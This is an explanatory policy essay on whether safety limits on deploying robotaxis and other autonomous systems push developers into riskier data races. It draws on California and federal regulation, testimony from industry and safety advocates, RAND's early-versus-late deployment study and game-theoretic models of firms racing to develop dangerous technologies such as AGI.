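# Do Safety Limits on Field Deployment Push Developers into Riskier Data Races?

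## What deployment limits are and how they could backfire

Governments often restrict where, when or in what numbers autonomous systems may operate among the public. Developers often reply that operating among the public is how they learn to make the systems safe. California's rules for driverless taxis show this conflict. A company that wants to sell rides in cars with nobody at the wheel must first test the cars with a safety driver, a trained person who takes over when the automated system fails. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted the current rules in April 2026. For an ordinary car, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the company must log 50,000 miles with a safety driver and then another 50,000 without one before it may apply to run a commercial service. The California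 Assembly Transportation Committee counted 36 companies with permits to test with a driver and only six with permits to test without one. A company still testing with a safety driver learns a good deal about its software, but little about how passengers and other drivers behave when nobody is at the wheel.

Field deployment means operating a system in the real world among people who did not agree to a test, whether as a trial or a paid service. This includes a self-driving car company's first supervised mile on a public road, because other road users have not agreed to it. California law uses the word more narrowly. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* reserves "deployment" for operation outside a testing program, and its *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* allows members of the public to ride in a test car as long as nobody pays. The broader definition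 suits a question about risk and learning because both begin with that first mile.

A deployment limit is a rule that bars, delays, caps or confines field deployment for safety reasons. Such a rule creates a data gap, which is the safety knowledge a developer or regulator lacks because a system has not operated in the field. A data race is a competition among developers to gather operating experience fastest. According to the Assembly committee's figures, permit holders in California alone logged more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, nearly half of them without a driver.

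Most of the evidence on deployment limits comes from vehicles, but the same problem arises in finance and AI. Financial regulators face it when a start-up wants to try a new product on real customers. Some run a regulatory sandbox, which lets selected firms do this for a limited time, under supervision and sometimes with relaxed rules. Governments face it when they decide whether a developer may release a powerful AI model.

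### The forms a limit can take

- A ban: Washington, D.C., still has no legal route for driverless taxis, because a council committee killed a bill to allow them on November 12, 2026, as Bash (2026), in *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*, reported.
- Staged permitting, in which a regulator grants permission in steps and each step depends on the record built in the one before: California's progression from safety driver to paid service.
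- A fleet cap: the last version of the D.C. bill would have held each operator to 200 vehicles, according to Rogers (2026), in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*.
- A confined area: since November 11, 2026, California has barred the robotaxi company Waymo from its freeways, as Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reported.
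- An exemption with conditions: in July 2026 Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, received what Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) described as the first commercial exemption for a driverless car, a permission that runs out after two years.

Deployment limits can take effect before or after a system reaches the road. Waymo had been driving on California's freeways for years, and carrying the public on them for one, when the DMV withdrew permission. Three of its cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and the DMV cited recurring incursions of that kind. The company says the episode caused no collision or injury. Under the state's definition, however, an "imminent hazard" exists if severe injury is substantially likely should operations continue while the department investigates, even if no one has been hurt.

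Deployment limits can also have mixed motives. The D.C. bill that would have capped fleets would also have given rideshare drivers the right to organize, and an earlier version included a tax of 15 cents a mile to deter empty cars from circling. A developer loses the same experience whether a cap is meant to protect pedestrians or taxi drivers. But supporters of a rule written to protect jobs may want it even if it does nothing for safety, so calling it a failed safety rule would be odd.

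### The automation levels

Whether a rule covers a vehicle usually depends on the vehicle's automation level. The engineering body SAE International maintains the standard scale, which has six levels.

| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or intervenes for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Drives, and does the rest |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout and stays responsible |
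| 3 | Does the whole driving task under stated conditions | Sits ready to take over when the system asks |
| 4 | Does the whole driving task under stated conditions, and reaches a safe stop by itself if something fails | Nothing, within those conditions |
| 5 | Does the whole driving task wherever a person could | Nothing |

The important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. Driver assistance (Level 2) steers and brakes while a human watches the road, and automated driving (Level 3 and above) takes over the watching too. California's definition of the driving task includes detecting and responding to objects and events, so a car that keeps its lane and distance but relies on a person to notice a child at the curb is doing only part of the task. The "stated conditions" are called the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and hours for which the developer designed the system.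 A robotaxi that covers one city and stops for heavy snow is a Level 4 vehicle.

California's permit rules begin at Level 3, so the automation level is their rule trigger, the fact that brings a product under a rule. (For an AI model, the trigger might be its release to the public.) A safety driver does not change the level, because it depends on what the system is capable of or designed to do. A Level 4 prototype with an attentive employee in the front seat is still an autonomous test vehicle and needs a permit. A carmaker selling a Level 2 system does not need one, although the two cars may look much alike to a passenger.

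### Who regulates what in the United States

Traditionally, the federal government oversees vehicle safety standards, states license drivers, and local governments regulate road use, as Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* describes. Automated driving fits this division badly because the vehicle is now also the driver.

At the federal level, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets vehicle design standards, and manufacturers certify their own compliance. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration regulates the operation of commercial trucks. For nearly a decade NHTSA has invited developers of automated systems to submit a safety self-assessment, but the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that these are voluntary and that the agency neither approves them nor comments on them. NHTSA does require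 incident reports, which notify a regulator of a crash, malfunction or rule violation. These reports provide counts of incidents, but to calculate rates a regulator also needs exposure data, the miles or trips over which the incidents occurred. California's new rules require companies to report their test miles every month.

The federal standards do limit deployment of cars with no steering wheel or pedals, which cannot meet rules that assume a driver, so their makers need an exemption. Zoox applied for one. NHTSA is now investigating Tesla over the Cybercabs it has deployed in Austin, and Bode (2026), a harsh critic of the company, accuses it of refusing to take part in the exemption process. The limit may not last, because the Department of Transportation has proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals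 In Autonomous Vehicles*. The department is also working on new requirements for how such cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

States decide whether an automated system may use their roads. California requires a DMV permit, and robotaxis must also comply with the rules of the state's Public Utilities Commission. Applicants to the DMV must now describe their safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. But Covington warns that federal law may override California's rules on the vehicle itself, such as the requirement for a light that shows when the system is engaged.

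Local governments have the least authority to limit deployment. California now lets local emergency officials order autonomous vehicles out of an area, and companies must send the instruction to their fleets within two minutes. Transport officials in San Diego called for greater local control after the freeway order and an incident at a trolley station, Murga (2026) reports in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*.

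The resulting state rules varied in 2026. *States Ramp Up Autonomous Vehicle Laws as Deployment Expands*, by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, counted 26 states that allowed full deployment as of April. Texas has a new law, which ABC13 Houston covered in June in *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Bills failed in seven other states that Axios lists, from Oregon to Maryland, and cities such as Minneapolis and New Orleans have begun drafting ordinances for autonomous cars already being tested on their streets. California has adopted new regulations, but the Teamsters union sued the state's DMV over them in August, according to *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Jenkins, 2026).

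Congress could override much of this but so far has not. The SELF DRIVE Act, which a House panel advanced in February, would preempt state laws on autonomous vehicles (Bloomberg Government, *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads*, 2026). A separate highway bill would create a federal framework for automated trucks, including a safety case showing that the truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. That bill cleared the House transportation committee by 62 votes to 2 in May (Peters, Fischer and Little, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, 2026). In July, Ogozalek (*Graves*, 2026) reported that the full House would not take it up until after the August recess. Developers therefore still face different rules in different states, so a limit in one state can push activity into another.

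### The argument that limits backfire

The claim that a deployment limit can make matters worse is a chain of four links:

1. The limit causes a data gap.
2. The gap gives developers a reason to get round the limit.
3. They do so by moving to a place with looser rules, by restructuring the product so that the rule no longer applies, or by rushing the testing that the rule still allows.
4. The result is riskier than it would have been without the limit.

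Moving or restructuring an activity so that a looser rule applies to it is called regulatory arbitrage. Rushing is different because the developer follows the rule but cuts corners.

Each step in this argument can fail, including the one about the data gap. A limit cuts off some kinds of experience but not others. Waymo plans to keep testing on highways with a trained specialist in the car, but it loses driving with the public aboard and nobody at the wheel. Whether that loss matters depends on what the company still needs to learn. The state's terms for lifting the order give some idea, since Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes. Supervised cars can encounter those too, though less often if there are fewer of them.

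A gap also does not by itself give developers a motive to race. If a rule binds every competitor equally, none of them falls behind the others, and a developer may wait. The pressure is greater when rivals elsewhere keep driving, as seems to have happened with trucks. Until April 2026 California barred autonomous vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more, and the law firm Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) observes that automated trucking advanced significantly in Texas in the meantime. California lost considerable ground to Texas and Arizona, according to the trade journal CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. That fits the claim that limits make developers move, but it does not prove it, because long freight corridors would draw truck developers to Texas under any rules. States also try to attract developers.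 The Regulatory Review's *State Regulation Fosters Autonomous Vehicle Development* found that lawmakers wrote accommodating rules because they believed they were competing with other states for jobs.

The freeway order produced the opposite response. Waymo had been using freeways in five of its operating areas, three of them outside California (Phoenix, Miami and Austin). *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reported that the company stopped in all five. One company's decision over a few weeks is limited evidence, but it shows that a developer barred from an activity in one state will not always continue it in others.

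Of the ways deployment limits could backfire, rushing is the hardest to observe from outside. A company that must log a fixed number of miles could log them on the emptiest roads. California blocks the crudest version of this by requiring test miles to cover the whole intended operational design domain, but mileage totals don't show how tired the safety drivers were.

### Riskier than what?

Arguments about deployment limits most often go wrong at the last link, because "riskier" can mean riskier than if everybody obeyed the limit or riskier than if the limit did not exist. Only the second comparison can show that the limit backfired. Evasion nearly always looks bad beside perfect obedience, so the first comparison would count against almost any rule that somebody evades.

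Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer with no limit would drive 10 million driverless miles in its home state and have two serious crashes per million miles, or 20 in total. Under a limit that it obeys, it drives 1 million supervised miles at one crash per million, so it has one crash. Under a limit that it partly evades, it drives the same supervised miles but also takes a less tested system to a looser state, where it covers 4 million miles at three crashes per million. It then has 13 crashes across the two states, which is far worse than if it had obeyed the limit but still better than if there had been no limit. With these mileages, the limit backfires only if the crash rate in the looser state exceeds 4.75 per million, more than double the rate with no limit.

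If the data gap leaves the developer with a worse system five years later, the total should include that system's later crashes, along with crashes by human drivers whom a better system would have replaced. These human-driver crashes can happen even if every developer fully obeys the rules. They are a serious objection to the delay some limits cause, but they don't support the idea that limits drive developers to evade the rules.

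The no-limit comparison requires a lot of evidence when applied to real events. The Regulatory Review cites a finding by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal crash investigator, that Arizona's relaxed permitting contributed to a fatal crash in 2018. Taken alone, the finding is evidence against lax rules. It would count against strict rules only if the car was in Arizona because of a stricter rule elsewhere, and if the same car would have been less dangerous in that other place with no rule in force.

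Nobody can observe what would happen without a deployment limit, so the evidence has to come from comparing the same company under two sets of rules, or the same state before and after a rule change. Without the limit, federal recalls and lawsuits would still constrain developers to some extent. ABC13 Houston reported that Waymo recalled vehicles in 2026 after one drove into floodwater in Texas, and a recall of that kind does not depend on a state permit.

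## Three views of what deployment limits do

People who argue about deployment limits mostly disagree about where the danger comes from. Some think it comes from delay, so a limit backfires by slowing learning and sending the activity elsewhere. Others think it comes from competition, which a limit restrains. A third group thinks a limit can backfire or restrain competition, depending on its design. The fullest statements of all three views come from the debate over self-driving cars, much of it in testimony to Congress.

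### View one: limits backfire

Most holders of this view are industry groups and free-market policy institutes. They include the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, to which Waymo, Zoox and Uber belong, the Goldwater Institute in Phoenix, the US Chamber of Commerce, and the Manhattan Institute, whose report *Autonomous Now* blames policy barriers for delaying safer roads and cheaper transport. Some AI developers argue along similar lines. OpenAI, for one, has defended releasing its models to the public gradually, so that it and everyone else can learn from each model before a stronger one arrives. The argument has three premises:

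1. An autonomous system becomes safe largely by operating in the real world.
2. Delay costs lives that the system would have saved.
3. A limit in one place moves the activity to a place with looser rules.

The claim about learning depends on how driving software improves. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), the research organization RAND's account of its own study, explains that the software gets better as it encounters more roads, weather and situations, and that small fleets with safety drivers encounter them slowly. A blog post, *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development*, compares the cars to teenagers, whom society lets drive despite the danger because they can't become safer adult drivers any other way.

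But experience does not automatically improve safety. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, gives an example in *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record* (2026). In December 2024, a federal advisory committee warned that automated cars might fail at intersections where traffic signals were out. A year later, Waymo's cars added to gridlock in San Francisco during a blackout. Waymo said it had planned for single signal failures but not for somewhat wider ones. The company did learn from the blackout, but the committee had already described the problem without that experience.

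The claim about delay rests on projections and on Waymo's record. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter for the Record on SELF DRIVE Act* (2026) estimates that widespread use of automated cars could prevent 12,000 deaths a year. *Autonomous Vehicles Thrive in Arizona’s Free-Market Fast Lane* (Norman, 2025), a Goldwater report, cites Waymo's figure of 78 percent fewer injury crashes than the average human driver over 20 million miles around Phoenix.

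Those injury results are good, but there is too little data to draw much from them about deaths. Human drivers have about one fatality per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have only about half a fatality in the 56.7 million driverless miles that Waymo reviewed in 2025. "No one has enough data to know anything about fatalities yet," the engineer Philip Koopman told The New Republic. Zipper (2026) scorns the inference that rules slowing the cars' deployment are in effect killing people. There are also other ways to save those lives. In *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith* (2026), Smith points out that driving in the United States is twice as dangerous per mile as in Canada or Australia, and neither country got its lower rate from robotaxis. But a country could both improve its roads and admit automated cars, so this weakens the claim that delay kills people but doesn't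 refute it.

The two sides agree more than they admit about companies moving between states. Norman contrasts California, where he says getting from proposal to road takes more than two years, with Arizona, where 13 companies have permission to operate. Farrah (2026), speaking as head of the industry association in *Testimony of Jeff Farrah*, extends the argument to international competition and warns that China will take the lead if American rules stay unsettled. Koopman, who wants stricter rules, also told Congress that companies shop among states for favorable laws, but he sees this as a reason for a national minimum. Smith adds that loose rules are not the only attraction, because some companies chose California for the certainty they thought it offered.

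Norman, Farrah and the Chamber argue that limits slow a good technology and send it elsewhere. None of these advocates claims that limits make testing hastier, so their charge is weaker than the claim that limits make the data race more dangerous. Even the slowing is hard to see in the industry's total mileage. Farrah told a 2025 U.S. House of Representatives hearing that his members' autonomous miles on American public roads had gone from 70 million to 145 million in about a year.

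### RAND's comparison of early and late deployment

*The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, is the best-known attempt to quantify the effects of delaying deployment. It compares a policy that lets consumers use automated cars once the cars are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75 or 90 percent safer.

Their model estimates annual road deaths with and without automated cars. The user supplies the assumptions: how much people drive, how safe ordinary cars become, how fast automated cars spread, how safe they are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade them. Kalra and Groves ran it on 500 possible futures. Early introduction saved more lives in the near term in most of them, and waiting never saved more over the long term. At worst, waiting cost more than half a million lives. RAND's account gives two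 of those futures in detail:

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Year the cars reach consumers | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10 percent better than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Year the cars are nearly perfect (about 90 percent safer) | 2035 | 2040 |
| Time until they cover 80 percent of miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

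A rough reconstruction shows why early introduction saves more lives. The lives saved each year equal the deaths expected without the cars, multiplied by the cars' share of miles and their safety advantage. If 53,000 people a year would die without the cars (more than now, because the scenario assumes travel grows) and both the share and the safety advantage rise linearly, early introduction saves about 1.11 million lives by 2070 and late introduction about 570,000, close to RAND's totals. Only about 75,000 of the 1.11 million are saved before 2035, while the early cars are still improving. From 2040 the cars are equally safe under both policies, but early introduction stays ahead because its cars have had 20 more years to spread.

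The effect of the data gap therefore depends mainly on the length of the wait. In RAND's late scenario, cars kept from consumers don't become nearly perfect until 2040. By the same rough arithmetic, a wait of about six years would save as many lives as early introduction. Kalra and Groves acknowledge that rapid improvement without widespread deployment could close the gap, but call this implausible.

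Waymo's record since then suggests that developers may have options besides selling cars to everyone and waiting for perfection. In San Francisco, according to Farrah, its driverless cars had 0.87 injury crashes per million miles on surface streets over nearly 30 million miles, 89 percent fewer than the 8.04 for human drivers. These figures come from a trade group and cover only injury crashes in one city. Waymo achieved this record with a tiny share of American driving, but it did so by carrying passengers with nobody at the wheel, so the case for learning from field deployment still holds.

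The study's case for early release assumes that the cars are 10 percent safer when they arrive, but RAND concedes that there is no accepted method of telling whether a car has reached that mark. The study does not justify releasing a car that is worse than a human driver or one whose safety is unknown. It also does not consider developers who leave or redesign their products. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) states that the model does not predict how fast the cars will spread or improve. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, an autonomous-vehicle company, and stated that he had no influence on the work.

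Kalra herself did not recommend release at 10 percent. She thought the best threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, because a public backlash after one crash could stop the whole industry and lead to the most deaths of any outcome.

### View two: competition creates the risk

Consumer and safety groups tend to fear the race among developers more than the rules. The Center for Auto Safety and Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety both take this position. Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University and the main author of a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, set out the reasoning in his *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023). Combined with the safety groups' own testimony, it has four premises:

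1. Developers are under heavy pressure to deploy before their rivals.
2. Where few rules cover the driving software, that pressure leads some of them to cut corners.
3. A rule that binds every developer takes away the reward for cutting corners.
4. People on public roads bear the resulting risk without having agreed to it.

The pressure comes from investors as well as rivals. A company has to meet milestones to get its next round of funding, and Koopman argues that this gives it "a huge incentive to cut corners on safety" and hope for luck. The expense of a crash does deter recklessness, and every other developer saw the robotaxi company Cruise stop operating after its car dragged a pedestrian in a 2023 crash. But if a bad crash turns the public against the whole industry, as Kalra feared, the company that took the risk bears only part of the damage.

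Later evidence fits Koopman's account of incentives better than his forecast. In 2023 he saw no independently vetted data showing that automated driving improved safety, and he thought the technology might need another 5 to 25 years to mature. Waymo's injury figures look better than that forecast suggested, and Waymo built much of its record in lightly regulated Arizona. But Waymo's care is not proof that its rivals would be as careful under the same rules, and the danger in a data race comes from the developer most willing to take risks.

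A common rule helps only if it covers all the systems companies could deploy. Brooks (2026), who directs the Center for Auto Safety, objects that the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill that would override state rules, starts at Level 3 and so excludes driver assistance (Level 2). He says that Level 2 cars have been implicated in far more deaths and injuries over the past decade than Levels 3, 4 and 5 combined. This compares totals rather than rates. According to Farrah, tens of millions of vehicles have driver assistance, so Level 2 would have the higher total even if it were safer per mile. But Brooks is right that a limit on automated driving alone gives companies a reason to stay at Level 2.

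Few holders of this view want a ban. Koopman asked Congress to make companies follow their own industry's safety standards and certify that they had done so. Cathy Chase, the president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, called for minimum federal standards, AI Online reported. Brooks opposed a bill that would raise the number of vehicles a manufacturer may deploy under exemptions from federal standards from 2,500 to 90,000, and would automatically approve an application if NHTSA took more than a year to decide. A safety standard constrains how a company builds and tests and may only slightly reduce the field data it collects, whereas a cap on vehicles reduces that data directly. The argument about learning therefore applies mainly to caps, bans and long waits.

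### The argument from public consent

The fourth premise is a moral claim, and it could hold even if the limits saved no lives. Brooks told Congress that anyone who shares the road with a poorly supervised Level 2 car is "effectively a human test subject". Safety advocates had already argued that public roads should not be test tracks for private technology (Streetsblog, 2023). The same reasoning applies in medicine, where researchers may not expose people to risk in order to learn something unless those people agree. A robotaxi passenger agrees by ordering the ride, but the cyclist in the next lane does not. Since no company can get consent from everyone on a street, a public authority must set the terms on their behalf.

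One objection is that ordinary driving also imposes risks on people who never agreed to them. Smith calls the age of the automobile "an enormous social experiment" that is still killing about 100 Americans a day. Delay also harms people who never agreed to it, such as those killed by a drunk driver in a year when an automated car might have been driving instead. If the automated car is safer than the driver it replaces, the cyclist is better off with it on the road, even if nobody asked for the cyclist's consent.

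Koopman answers that an average can hide who bears the risk. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagines a case where robotaxi passengers face no risk of death while the risk to pedestrians triples. Total deaths fall, but the pedestrians have a fair complaint. He also responds to the comparison with teenagers by noting that young drivers are a small share of traffic and mature within a few years, whereas immature software could come to drive a large share of a city's cars and stay immature for longer.

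Farrah cites a J.D. Power survey in which 77 percent of robotaxi riders were comfortable with the cars being on the roads for testing. Only 35 percent of non-riders in the same cities and 21 percent of people nationally agreed. He concludes that exposure builds trust. That may well be true, although people who already trust the cars are more likely to ride in them. The figures also show that people who chose the risk are more comfortable with it than people who didn't. Farrah's association wants Congress to let developers carry members of the public and freight while testing vehicles that do not meet federal standards. That would expose more people to the testing, including other road users who have not volunteered for it.

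Taken strictly, the argument would forbid even the first mile of supervised driving. It works better as an argument about who decides. Smith thinks communities should be free to restrict automated vehicles, and compares that freedom to a steam valve that keeps pressure from building in a boiler. He would not advise any town to ban the vehicles, and would tell residents to be "concerned about automated driving but terrified about conventional driving".

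### View three: the effect depends on design

Smith belongs in the third group. So, in practice, do California's DMV, with its staged permitting, and the financial regulators that run regulatory sandboxes. Scholars use the term adaptive regulation for rules that a regulator revises as evidence comes in. Smith and Wansley (2026), in *Regulating Robotaxis*, argue that the social impact of robotaxis depends on how governments regulate them. The case for limits that widen with a supervised record has three premises:

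1. A developer can learn most of what it needs from field deployment that starts small and grows.
2. The record it builds lets the regulator decide when to widen permission and when to withdraw it.
3. A developer that expects to advance has less reason to leave or to redesign its product.

Small deployments can miss dangers that appear only at scale. One stalled car at a dark intersection is a nuisance, but hundreds can overwhelm the staff who help them remotely, as happened in the San Francisco blackout. Smith warns that an earthquake or a regional outage would be far worse, and could come when there are many more automated cars. A clean record with 200 cars is therefore only moderate evidence that 20,000 would be safe. This is a reason to ask new questions at each step rather than treat a permit as final. Smith wants the company to keep updating the safety case for as long as the vehicle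 is on the road.

The regulator also needs honest records and staff who can interpret them. Smith describes NHTSA and its trucking counterpart as tiny agencies whose mandates are already impossible. After the 2023 crash, Cruise showed regulators a video of a human driver hitting the pedestrian, but left out its own car dragging her about 20 feet. It later paid a criminal fine. Smith wants regulators to judge whether a company deserves trust, because proving a system's safety directly takes millions of miles of driving. That is sensible, but a company that reports its failures may look worse than one that hides them, so regulators need data they can check.

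The industry is closer to its critics on this point than its talk of barriers suggests. Farrah supports a required safety case, a national repository of safety data, and a voluntary program in which companies would operate new designs under federal oversight. The two sides disagree about who should check the safety case. Farrah would have companies hand it over on request. Brooks calls the version in the SELF DRIVE Act a quiz that manufacturers "write themselves, grade themselves, and never have to turn in". A lawyer whose analysis Smart Cities Dive (2026) summarized read the draft as requiring companies to submit the safety case, though they could certify it themselves. If nobody outside the company examines the record, the limit is relaxed based only on the developer's own claims.

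If permission depends on accumulated experience, that experience becomes more valuable, and the rule could intensify the data race it is meant to manage. It could also favor whichever company started first, which is a concern for those who, like Smith and Wansley, worry about a single company dominating the market. California's mileage thresholds are small compared with what permit holders already log there, so they probably have little of either effect. A much higher threshold, or one that ranked companies against each other, would be more likely to have them.

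Some of the people cited for the other views end up near this one. Koopman proposes minimum conditions, among them that the cars cause no more harm overall than human drivers, shift no substantial risk onto a particular group such as pedestrians, and obey the rules of the road unless they have good reason not to. Once a car is no worse than human drivers on overall harm, he would not delay it to improve that figure, though it would still have to meet the other conditions. Kalra is also close to this view, with a threshold between average and nearly perfect. The researchers mostly disagree about the conditions for deployment, while much of the public argument is about whether to put the cars on the road now or keep them off it.

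### Where the views part

Four questions of fact divide the three views, and none has the same answer for every industry.

Koopman's level playing field exists only if the limit covers every rival. A limit can leave out a neighboring state, a foreign country or a product one automation level down, and formal models of races show when such gaps make things worse. Farrah and Koopman both want national rules for this reason, though they want very different rules.

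Developers can learn from sources other than field data, including simulation, closed tracks, miles with a safety driver and reports of rivals' crashes. The more they learn this way, the sooner a good system will be ready under deployment limits, and the weaker the case that those limits lead to more deaths. RAND's result depends heavily on the assumption that this learning is slow.

Norman's comparison of Arizona with California shows that companies escape limits by going where they are welcome. It is a separate question whether companies that do this, or that redesign a product to stay below the threshold that triggers a rule, create more risk than they would with no limit.

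To work, supervised access has to let good developers through and catch bad ones before they expand. Few of California's permit holders have advanced to testing without a driver. The state may be holding back companies that are not ready, or companies that could become ready only by driving, and the low number fits both explanations equally well.

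## When models predict that a limit calms or worsens a race

A small example with illustrative numbers shows when Koopman is right that a rule binding every developer removes the reward for cutting corners, and when Norman is right that developers will leave instead. Two firms compete for a market worth 10. They split it if their data are equal, and otherwise the firm with more data takes it all. Each firm can test carefully or hastily. Hasty testing gathers more data, but it costs the firm 3 in crashes and repairs and the public 8.

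| One firm's profit | Rival tests carefully | Rival tests hastily |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests carefully | 5 | 0 |
| Firm tests hastily | 7 | 2 |

A firm earns 2 more by testing hastily, whatever its rival does. So both firms test hastily, their data end up equal again, each earns 2, and the public loses 16. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm's best choice leaves both worse off than if both had held back.

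Suppose a rule bans hasty testing and both firms obey. Each earns 5, which is 3 more than it would without the rule, and the public loses nothing. A company may therefore have selfish reasons to want its own industry regulated.

Next, suppose either firm can pay to move its testing to a place without the rule and bring the data home. If the rival stays, moving earns 7 minus the moving cost, and staying earns 5. If the rival moves, moving too earns 2 minus the cost, and staying earns nothing. Either way, a firm gains by moving only if the move costs less than 2. Below that cost both firms leave, and above it both stay and the rule works as intended.

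Firms that move away test as hastily as they would have with no rule. If each still does 8 units of harm to the public, the total is 16, the same as before, although different people bear it and the firms have wasted the cost of moving. The leaky rule harms the public more than no rule only if testing is more dangerous at the destination than it would have been at home without the rule. That could happen if the roads there are worse or nobody investigates crashes.

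Firms rarely face the same moving cost. If moving costs one firm 1 and the other 3, only the first leaves. It takes the whole market and earns 6, while the firm that stayed earns nothing. The public loses 8 instead of 16, so the rule backfires only if the destination is more than twice as dangerous as home. The firm that stayed has reason to complain, but its lost business is not evidence that the rule made anyone less safe.

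Whether the firms race depends on how much a lead is worth. If the leader took only 7 of the 10, each firm would do better by testing carefully, whatever its rival did, and neither would need a rule.

### How many rivals, and how much a lead is worth

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe. Dividing the same total resources among more firms shifts spending toward speed, so AGI arrives sooner and with more risk. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching AGI would, on average, leave them worse off.

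Firms behave this way because the catastrophe would hit everyone. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that drops out still suffers if a rival causes the disaster, so it may as well try to win. Road crashes don't hit every firm in this way, and Cruise's rivals carried on after its 2023 crash.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that a cap on resources, such as computing power, can increase the risk when there are few firms, because each can spend extra resources on safety as well as speed. When there are many firms, extra resources make the race more dangerous. In their model, a firm that credibly commits to going slowly can also lead its rivals to slow down. In the two-firm example, such a promise would only give the market to the rival, since each firm does better by testing hastily, whatever the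 other does.

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about the number of players. In this model, each player decides how loosely to restrain its technology. Looser restraint makes a stronger product, but beyond some unknown point it causes a catastrophe for everyone, so the risk depends only on the least restrained product. A player that chooses looseness *x* wins with probability *x*^α divided by the sum of everyone's *x*^α, where α measures how decisive a stronger product is. When *N* players are tied, the gain from loosening a little is proportional to α(*N* − 1)/*N*². The fraction (*N* − 1)/*N*² is 1/4 for two players, 2/9 for three and 9/100 for ten, so the temptation to loosen is greatest with two.

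This holds when the prize is small compared with the loss from a catastrophe. By Polborn's condition, once the prize is worth more than the loss, three players are more dangerous than two. A regulator who wants to slow a race by issuing fewer permits therefore can't assume that fewer competitors means less risk. Polborn gives a clearer reason to make a limit cover every developer. In Polborn's model, all players end up equally reckless, at a level set by whichever of them most wants to win, so a limit that missed one reckless developer could leave much of the danger in place even if all the others complied.

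Rivals sometimes hold back without a rule. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continually adjust their development speed. Once the leading firm's capability passes a safety threshold, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Evenly matched firms both pause when they are slightly past the threshold, but race at full speed when they are far past it. Faster progress in safety does not rule out the race. These results suggest a limit would be easiest to agree on early, while the firms still prefer to pause.

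### Deploying too early and waiting too long

*AI Safety and Competition*, a 2026 Toulouse School of Economics working paper by Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, contains the closest of these models to a data race. Two firms each choose between deploying now and testing privately for one period before deciding whether to deploy. Deployment always reveals whether a product is safe, while the private test catches an unsafe product only some of the time. A firm that deploys first keeps more than half the market if its rival enters later, partly because data from its users improve the product. If the product proves unsafe, the firm withdraws it and pays for only part of the harm.

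Suppose the private test is perfect, so early deployment teaches the firms nothing more. Each product has a 52 percent chance of being unsafe, and if one is unsafe, so is the other. A safe product earns 1 per period and an unsafe one costs its maker 1. Early deployment then loses 0.04 on average, so two firms that coordinated would wait. The model's formulas show how the outcome changes with the share of the market that the first firm keeps:

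| First firm's later market share | Value of the head start | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 0.19 | Both deploy early |
| 55 percent | 0.024 | Each does whatever it expects the other to do |
| 53 percent | 0.014 | Both wait |

In the middle row, Choi and colleagues attribute early deployment to fear of missing out. In that case, a rule may only need to assure each firm that the other will wait. With a 90 percent share, the reward for moving first is so large that assurance would not be enough, and the rule would need enforcement.

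In the same model, firms can also deploy too little. If private tests are poor and the two products are likely to share their flaws, each firm would rather let the other go first and learn from its accidents. Sometimes one or both hold back even though they would earn more if both deployed. A deployment limit would not help and could widen the data gap. Sharing what the first firm learned could also worsen the problem by making waiting more attractive.

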